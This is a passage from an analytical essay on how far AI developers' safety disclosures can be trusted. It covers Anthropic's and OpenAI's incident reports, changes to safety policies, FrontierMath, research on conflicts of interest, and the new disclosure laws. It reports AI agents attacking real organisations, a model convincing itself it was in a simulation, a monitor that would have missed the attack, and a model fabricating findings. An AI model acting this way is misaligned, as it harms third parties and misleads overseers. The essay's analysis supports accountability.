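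Some facts in the same post did not fit this well. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew the claim. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and changed what it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real barely changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

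In July, Anthropic pointed out, as an encouraging sign, that its newest model stopped attacking once it realised its target was real. When researchers reran that episode, the model usually kept attacking, so the original result may have been luck.

In July, Anthropic's staff inferred what the models believed from what the models had written. They invented nothing, but the inference favoured the company because it pointed to a faulty set-up, which is easier to fix than a reckless model. Anthropic attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly, and it published within a week of finding them. But it could have written just as quickly that the models had described the systems as simulated.

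### Results chosen for publication

A developer can also mislead readers with accurate studies if it publishes only those whose results it likes. OpenAI faced this complaint about its economic research in late 2025.

Four anonymous people told the magazine WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on AI's possible economic harm, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a parting message from one of those who left, the economist Tom Cunningham. He described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Futurism's *Closed Book* changed this to "propaganda arm", which is stronger than the wording WIRED attributed to him.

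Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that the company should act as a responsible leader and take agency for outcomes. OpenAI also told WIRED that it had hired a chief economist and expanded the team's work to cover how AI is used, its benefits and its effects on society.

Kwon has a point, because a company that may be causing a problem should do more than write papers about it. But that is a reason to act on unwelcome findings, not to withhold them. A wider research programme doesn't answer the complaint either, since a team can study many subjects and still publish only the results that suit the company. The complaint does rest on anonymous sources, however, and Cunningham declined to comment. OpenAI could do much to settle the matter by listing the studies its economists started and what became of each.

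### A warning on launch day

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and announced stronger protections for the model the same morning. TIME also published an interview that morning with Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to use the model to make something like COVID. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that TIME published its article too early, took it down, and republished it at about the time the model was released.

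Anthropic's notice was more restrained than the interview. In it, the company said it had not established that the model needed the stronger protections and was adding them because it couldn't rule out the need.

Some of this timing was sensible. Customers should learn about a model's dangers by the time they can use it, and Anthropic's policy tied its protections to the release. But the interview was optional, and it put the most frightening claim about the model into the first day's coverage, before independent researchers could try the version on sale.

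A company may also announce bad news and a new product at the same time. On 2 September 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) covered both Anthropic's response to the break-ins and a new system for business customers that looks for misuse without retaining their data. Such timing is not evidence that a finding was wrong, but it is a reason to wait for other accounts before judging how serious a danger is or how good the remedy is.

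### A promise that changed

The launch of Opus 4 also started an argument about an older promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered the next level of danger. Anthropic (2023) had not yet worked out ASL-4 but committed to define the tests for it before first training an ASL-3 model.

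In May 2025 Obsolete pointed out that Anthropic was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having kept its 2023 promise to define thresholds for ASL-4 and detailed tests to give early warning of a model reaching them. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and cited a revision from October 2024. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy did define thresholds for ASL-4. The policy did include these, for instance the ability to substantially help a state's programme to develop biological or chemical weapons, but Obsolete found none of the promised tests in it.

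Anthropic had dropped the promise seven weeks earlier, in the 31 March 2025 changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Its stated reason was that dangerous abilities do not come grouped in discrete levels. On its website, Anthropic summarised the March changes as minor and left this one out. It revised the policy again on 14 May, eight days before the launch, and also described that revision as minor. The May revision excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop.

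Obsolete's word "quietly" was therefore a fair description of how Anthropic handled the website, but not of how it handled the policy itself. The spokesperson made things worse by citing an older revision than the one in which Anthropic had explained its decision.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its whole Responsible Scaling Policy. Among its reasons, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest protections alone. The company could have made the ASL-4 requirements easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

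As of July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer lists required controls for future levels. It calls for developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low enough. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. Many of its own plans are "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, on which it will grade its progress. Some firmer commitments remain, such as delaying a very capable model if necessary when no competitor is close behind.

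In its February explanation, Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally left the later levels largely undefined and hoped to develop them. It did not mention that in 2023 it had given itself a deadline.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, favoured honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also feared that other developers would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on thezvi, that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every developer's safety promises worthless.

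That last conclusion goes too far. The new policy is probably a better guide to what Anthropic will do, and abandoning a plan is different from misreporting a test. But outsiders have good reason to give the company's next long-range promise less weight, since Anthropic faced some criticism for dropping this one and few other consequences. Critics could make their case because the company keeps its old policies online. A developer that deleted them might have avoided the criticism too.

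### Who disclosed the break-ins first

An admission is better evidence of candour when nobody else was about to disclose the same facts. Anthropic's July announcement meets this test fairly well. Its staff searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and the two victims they could reach had noticed nothing. The news might have come out without the announcement, but that was because Anthropic had already told those victims and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

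In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which its first search had missed. Staff found it while gathering records for METR, so preparing for an outside investigation helped them find it. They then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

The most damaging admission in the September report concerned Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Only one had been trained on tasks designed to teach it to respect boundaries and accept failure when something legitimately blocked its way. The other scored slightly worse on alignment tests, although the gap was small enough to be chance. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this, and Anthropic had little reason to make it up.

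Anthropic also reported that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. The model's insistence that it was in a simulation had misled the monitor too.

Other results were more reassuring. In a simulated version of the attack, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic cautioned that the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

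Readers can check some of this against Anthropic's published record of the Mythos 5 attack. For the other six runs, they depend on the company's summaries. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR access to records and employees for eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate all four incidents. A list of METR's publications up to 5 November includes no report on them.

OpenAI had less choice about its own account of 4 August because outside testers had found both incidents it described. Irregular told OpenAI about one on 29 July, and the UK AI Security Institute told it about the other on 3 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the Institute also published its own report on 4 August. Readers therefore had a second source for the incident the Institute had reported to OpenAI.

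OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that in the Institute's test, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. It also made attack code reachable from the internet, but the attempt failed. The Institute counted 19 such events, 17 of which involved another developer's models. In Irregular's test, an OpenAI model broke into a real website whose name happened to match the fictional target's.

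Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company after the same kind of coincidence in one of Irregular's tests. OpenAI wrote that its model had mistaken the site for part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew a similar claim about a model's beliefs in September after testing it. OpenAI may be right about its own model, but it gave readers no record of the run and no experiment to support its claim.

Admitting one incident is weak evidence that there are no others. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters made it public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

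### The charge that alarm is marketing

Many people suspect that developers' warnings of danger are really advertising or lobbying. One disputed warning is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work.

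On a security blog, mbgsec (2025) objected that Anthropic had shared no hard technical data that others could use to investigate, such as traces to look for in their own systems, code samples or recordings of network traffic. The author also wondered why Chinese attackers who needed secrecy would use Claude when many Chinese models were available.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saw the report as part of an attempt to frighten politicians into regulating open models out of existence. Meta had released open models, so it also had a stake in how they were regulated. A month earlier David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators.

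The break-ins of July 2026 revived the suspicion that AI companies disclose safety problems for publicity. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta joked that Anthropic was boasting of having more victims than OpenAI. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* quotes Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, warning that AI companies trying to use such incidents for marketing and fundraising were "playing with fire", because a victim's complaint could lead to prosecution. If he is right about the law, that risk gives companies a reason not to disclose break-ins for publicity.

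Mehta's joke also fits the July announcement poorly. Anthropic stressed that Claude had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and had found no complex flaws. But it also listed several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, most of which favored Anthropic. If the post was promotional, it promoted Anthropic's carefulness more than Claude's power.

The espionage report is harder to judge. Anthropic included the unflattering detail that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. A company may also have good reasons to keep technical traces private, for example to protect victims. The incidents of 2026 have since shown that agents can break into real organisations with little human help, which makes the general warning more believable, but they don't confirm Anthropic's account of this campaign or who was behind it.

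A developer that sincerely feared its technology would also ask for regulation, so the request alone reveals little about its motives. The content of the rules it proposes reveals more. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide whether each leading developer's safety argument is good enough, and that they try to spare smaller companies unnecessary burdens. Such rules would restrict Anthropic and would be a poor way to keep out small competitors, although they could hurt a large company that releases open models.

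Several kinds of evidence would help to distinguish a sincere warning from promotion:

- The developer's private estimates of the danger match its public ones. A court or a regulator could compare them.
- It acts on the warning at its own expense, and continues when competitors don't.
- It reports dull and humiliating failures as readily as impressive ones. Nobody would buy Claude because Anthropic forgot to run its filters on the contractors' platforms.
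- It lets a qualified outsider examine the evidence and say publicly whether it supports the claim. Anthropic could have done this with the traces missing from its espionage report.

People can both believe a warning and hope to profit from it, so even good evidence about their motives won't show whether the danger is real.

### METR's notes on surprising findings

Assessors face some of the same temptations when they publish. METR (2025) described announcing an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them, although the programmers had expected to work faster. METR's staff worried that people would conclude that AI was useless, which many of the staff did not believe.

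METR considered leading with the programmers' overestimate of how much AI would help. That finding had stronger evidence and seemed more likely to hold elsewhere. But METR had also measured an actual slowdown, which fit poorly with its earlier research on AI's rapid progress. It put the slowdown in the title of the main graph, partly because its own view of AI might be wrong and it didn't want to play down a result that challenged that view.

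Since many people would see only the graph, METR put as much context as it could into the title and subtitle, including the programmers' experience and the size of the projects they worked on. It had learned to do this from its earlier work on the length of tasks that AI can complete. Many readers took that work to be about tasks of every kind, but METR had tested only software tasks that a computer could score. The earlier paper discussed this limit at length, but METR wished it had been clearer in places such as the blog post.

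METR tries not to seek attention in ways that make people's understanding of a result less accurate. It aims its research at informed sceptics and accepts that this sometimes reduces its influence. That is easier for an assessor than for a company with a product to sell. Even careful wording can be misread, and in January 2026 METR published another note to correct misreadings of its work on task length.

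## What disclosure can and cannot repair

Critics often ask developers to disclose more, and developers often agree. But disclosure can mean several things, and a company can do one thoroughly while leaving out the others.

### Interests, evidence and verification

- Disclosing an interest means telling readers what the people behind a finding stand to gain from it, such as fees, shares or a job.
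- Disclosing evidence means publishing what the finding rests on, such as the questions in a test, the model's answers and the scoring method.
- Verification means that someone without a stake in the finding checks the evidence against its source, by rerunning the test or reading the original records.

Disclosing an interest gives readers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show them where a mistake might be. Published evidence lets them look for mistakes in the reasoning, though only verification can show whether the company left something out.

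In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues studied undeclared ties between scientists and technology companies, and declared their own interests in unusual detail. They mentioned conference lodging that Google and Meta paid for, and a $50,000 Meta grant that named one of them but paid him nothing. But they released neither their data nor their code, because either could identify individual scientists. Readers therefore can't check which papers the team counted as tied to a company, or whether it classified them correctly.

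That is a good reason for secrecy, and the team described its statistical methods at length, so others could rebuild the data from the same public sources. Until somebody does, the declaration of interests adds nothing to the evidence for the paper's figures. However, a journal could have the list checked without publishing it by letting one reviewer inspect it in confidence, much as Anthropic let METR read the passages it had cut from a risk report.

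### How often interests go undeclared

Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined 295 papers about social media published in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They checked whether each of the 1,210 authors had received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, written papers with those companies' employees, or worked for them. They counted a tie only if it fell within the journal's disclosure period, which is three to five years.

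By this measure, 49% of the papers had a tie to at least one of the companies, but only 20% gave readers any sign of one. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

Some of these ties are slight. The most common was having co-written a paper with a company's employee, and a tie to one company counted even if the new paper was about another company's platform. Many scientists would not consider a paper they wrote with a Microsoft employee three years ago a conflict of interest. But the search must also have missed many ties. When the team compared public records with journal editors' CVs, the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

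The editors had ties too. About a third of the papers with an identified academic editor went to an editor with a recent company tie, and none of the published papers disclosed that tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had some tie once editors and reviewers are included. This estimate is less certain because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named.

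Hidden ties matter most in work that looks independent, such as an outside review or a test that several developers use.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a test of several hundred original and very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, commissioned them from mathematicians and announced the test in November 2024, when the best models could solve fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for supporting the project. The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

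In January 2025 a post on the online forum LessWrong drew attention to the late acknowledgement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the contract had kept Epoch AI from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. He confirmed that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions and had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six of the contributing mathematicians had not known that OpenAI would have this exclusive access, and that most of them were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

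OpenAI's access to the test answers was a better reason to doubt its score than its funding of the test. Paying for a hard test helps everyone, but a company that holds the answers could train its model on them or use them to choose the version that scores best. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did either. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was honest, but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own evaluation.

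Epoch AI then published the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch AI also promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they started work.

The 50 problems whose answers the developer lacks do more to repair the damage than the apology or the promise. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model solves 25% of the problems whose answers its developer has, but only five of these 50, which are equally hard. A model that could really solve 25% would do that badly less than 1% of the time, so the gap would be strong evidence that the higher score was inflated.

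In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it solved about 10% of the problems. There are innocent explanations for the difference from the December figure. OpenAI had tested an earlier version, probably with more computing power, and Epoch AI had since changed the set of problems. But customers who had relied on the December figure would have overestimated the released model, and no statement about funding could have corrected that.

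### When disclosure makes advice worse

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Their experiment involved 147 people, some of whom guessed the value of the coins in jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jars up close, and each suggested a value to a guesser.

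Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when it was too high. Half of the guessers with conflicted advisers learned how their adviser was paid, and the advisers knew whether their guesser would find out.

| Adviser's position | Average suggestion | Average guess | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
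| Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| Paid for high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Disclosure led the guessers to subtract $2.67 more from the suggestions than guessers who didn't know about the conflict. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4.00, and the guessers would have had to subtract nearly $10 to reach the average guess of people with unconflicted advisers. They earned less than the guessers who didn't know, while their advisers earned more.

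Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, and they may feel less guilty about exaggerating once they have given listeners fair warning.

Later experiments show that the effect of disclosure depends on the circumstances. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure worked better when the people receiving the advice could punish a biased adviser. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and many avoided one when they would have to disclose it. In experiments Sah published in 2019, disclosure even made advice less biased when the setting reminded advisers of their professional duty to put clients first.

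Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict of interest but felt more obliged to follow the advice, partly because refusing it would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when somebody else disclosed the conflict or when people could change their minds in private. A member of the public reading a system card probably feels little of this pressure, but an assessor who works in a developer's office and wants to be invited back may feel a lot of it.

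The coin experiment used strangers who met once and had no reputation to lose. AI developers publish repeatedly under their own names, and critics compare their reports with what happens later, so disclosure is probably less likely to make them exaggerate more. The guessers' mistake seems more likely to carry over to readers of safety reports, who also know the direction of the bias but not its size. Disclosing how the interest could have affected the work, for instance by naming the questions a developer ruled out, would help these readers more than disclosing only that the developer paid for it.

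### How much developers disclose

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 yes-or-no questions to count what 13 companies disclose about how they build their main models, what those models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 to 40, nearly back to its 2023 level of 37.

Scores varied widely around the average. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points from the previous year, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. Wan reports that the five scored companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle, and suggests that they want to avoid looking bad but gain little by being especially open. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more if it wants to, although IBM sells mainly to businesses and has different secrets to protect.

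Companies disclose more about safety tests than about most other subjects. They usually report that they ran the tests and what the scores were, though not how to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its model's training data. A model may do well on a question because it has already seen the answer, which was also the concern about o3's score on FrontierMath.

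A high score is evidence only of openness. The researchers gave companies credit for providing information, and that credit does not confirm that the information was true. Companies that wrote their own reports for the index also scored considerably higher than companies whose information the researchers had to collect themselves, so part of the score reflects willingness to write a report.

Kevin Klyman, an author of the index, took a job in October 2025 at Google, which the index scores. The paper states this on its first page and adds that the team had finalized all the scores before he started, that he took no further part and that a colleague reviewed his contributions. This disclosure is more useful than a bare statement that an author works for Google, because readers learn what the conflict was, when it began and what the team did about it.

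### What the rules require

Governments have begun to require some of this disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows in January 2027. Developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary.

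| Rule | Who chooses the assessor | What developers must publish | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer, if it uses one | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The developer, if it uses one | A similar framework and similar reports | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
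| EU Code | The developer, which must normally use one; the European Commission can also appoint experts | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce serious risks | Under the AI Act, a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | The developer, which promises to hire one | A plan for safety controls, but no audit results | No legal penalty |

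#### California and New York

The main duties in SB 53 apply to developers that build the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. For each new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though it may lawfully have used none. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

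Two less noticed terms directly affect credibility. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. A developer that redacts a published document must also describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could then verify the published version against the full one, but only after something has aroused suspicion.

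The fine of one million dollars is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any developer the rule covers, and only the attorney general can sue. A public finding that a company misled people about a catastrophic risk would probably hurt it more than the fine.

After the governor signed New York's Act in December 2025, lawmakers amended it to be closer to California's. The Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Neither state requires developers to let outsiders test their models.

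#### The European Code of Practice

The EU Code goes further by requiring a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for serious risks before release, in addition to its own tests. The developer can skip the outside test only if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or if the developer searched early but found no qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

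The full report goes to the EU's AI Office, so officials will often see evidence that the public doesn't. The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Of the four arrangements, only this one lets somebody other than the developer choose the assessor. The Code is optional, and Meta refused to sign it, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show some other way of complying with the Act.

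#### The White House accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have signed an accord promising four layers of control: technical controls on their models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the agreement names no common auditor and sets no testing method. It also creates no legal duties, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that President Trump called it morally binding.

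On 3 December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for its controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027. By the same date the companies will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

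The auditors will therefore arrive before the standards they are supposed to check. That could be useful if they are allowed to criticise the drafts. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. The published terms also don't require anyone to release the auditors' findings. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract, and outsiders would then know that it had an auditor but not how good its controls were.

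### OpenAI's two frameworks

A law that makes developers keep their published promises also gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI now has two safety frameworks that show how this can happen.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to the most serious dangers. OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework the EU Code requires.

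| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it covers | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control |
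| At the highest level of ability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Don't release the model while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers those that are a substantial advance | Covers some, for the risk of escaping oversight |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with" testers if it thinks a release warrants this and it is feasible | OpenAI "may solicit" outside views |

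Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one, and points out that breaking it can lead to penalties under SB 53. The criticism is right about halting development. The top tier of the 2026 document describes, in almost the same words, the cyberattack ability that OpenAI labelled "Critical" in 2025, but it omits the instruction to halt.

The newer framework is broader in other respects. It covers much smaller disasters, adds manipulation, and requires OpenAI to publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. The difference on outside testing is also smaller than the critics suggest, because the older framework already let OpenAI decide when testing was warranted. OpenAI has signed the EU Code and remains bound by its stricter terms, even if a public summary cautiously says "may".

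When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework, it wrote that the older one remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. That may well describe how its staff work, but the promise to halt then depends mostly on OpenAI's goodwill. The promise was tested soon afterwards, in August 2026, when the company decided that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused some of its training, announced new safeguards and said it would update the older framework. Ten days later it restarted its largest training run.

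The 2025 framework anticipated that OpenAI would write down safeguards for this level before any model reached it. Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had not yet done so, and argued that the company was improvising. The safeguards may still have been good, but outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with.

Critics had already tried to use the older framework as a legal standard, accusing OpenAI of breaking Californian law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI said it had complied. It published the narrower framework about three months later. There is no evidence that the accusation caused this, and a company with two sets of regulators to satisfy would want a separate document anyway. Any lawyer would still have advised OpenAI to leave out promises that the law didn't require.

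A modest promise that a company can be fined for breaking may be a better guide to its conduct than an ambitious one that it can drop. But readers need to know which promises are enforceable. A reader who found only the older framework on OpenAI's website could easily think that the law obliged the company to halt.

### A sample disclosure statement

A short statement at the front of a safety report could collect information that readers now have to search for or never learn. METR's reports already include some of this information. In an opinion piece in Financial Express, a start-up investor argues that a report should also record why anything was redacted and whether there was any material disagreement, so that a dispute over wording can't keep a finding from readers.

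Here is how an outside assessor might fill in such a statement, with invented details:

- **Funding:** The developer paid us no fee. It gave us free use of its models, worth about $60,000.
- **Authors' ties:** One of our five authors worked for the developer until March 2025 and still owns shares in it. She did not score any results.
- **Access:** We tested the final model for three weeks and interviewed six employees, whom the developer chose. We could not search its internal records.
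- **Questions excluded:** We asked to examine the developer's response to earlier incidents, and it declined.
- **Approval rights:** The developer read a draft and could remove trade secrets and security details. It could not block the report or change our conclusions.
- **Redactions:** The developer removed two passages about its monitoring system. One of them contained evidence for our second conclusion, which readers cannot fully assess without it.
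- **Unresolved disagreements:** The developer considers the remaining risk low. We think the evidence supports only "moderate", and its reply appears in full at the end.
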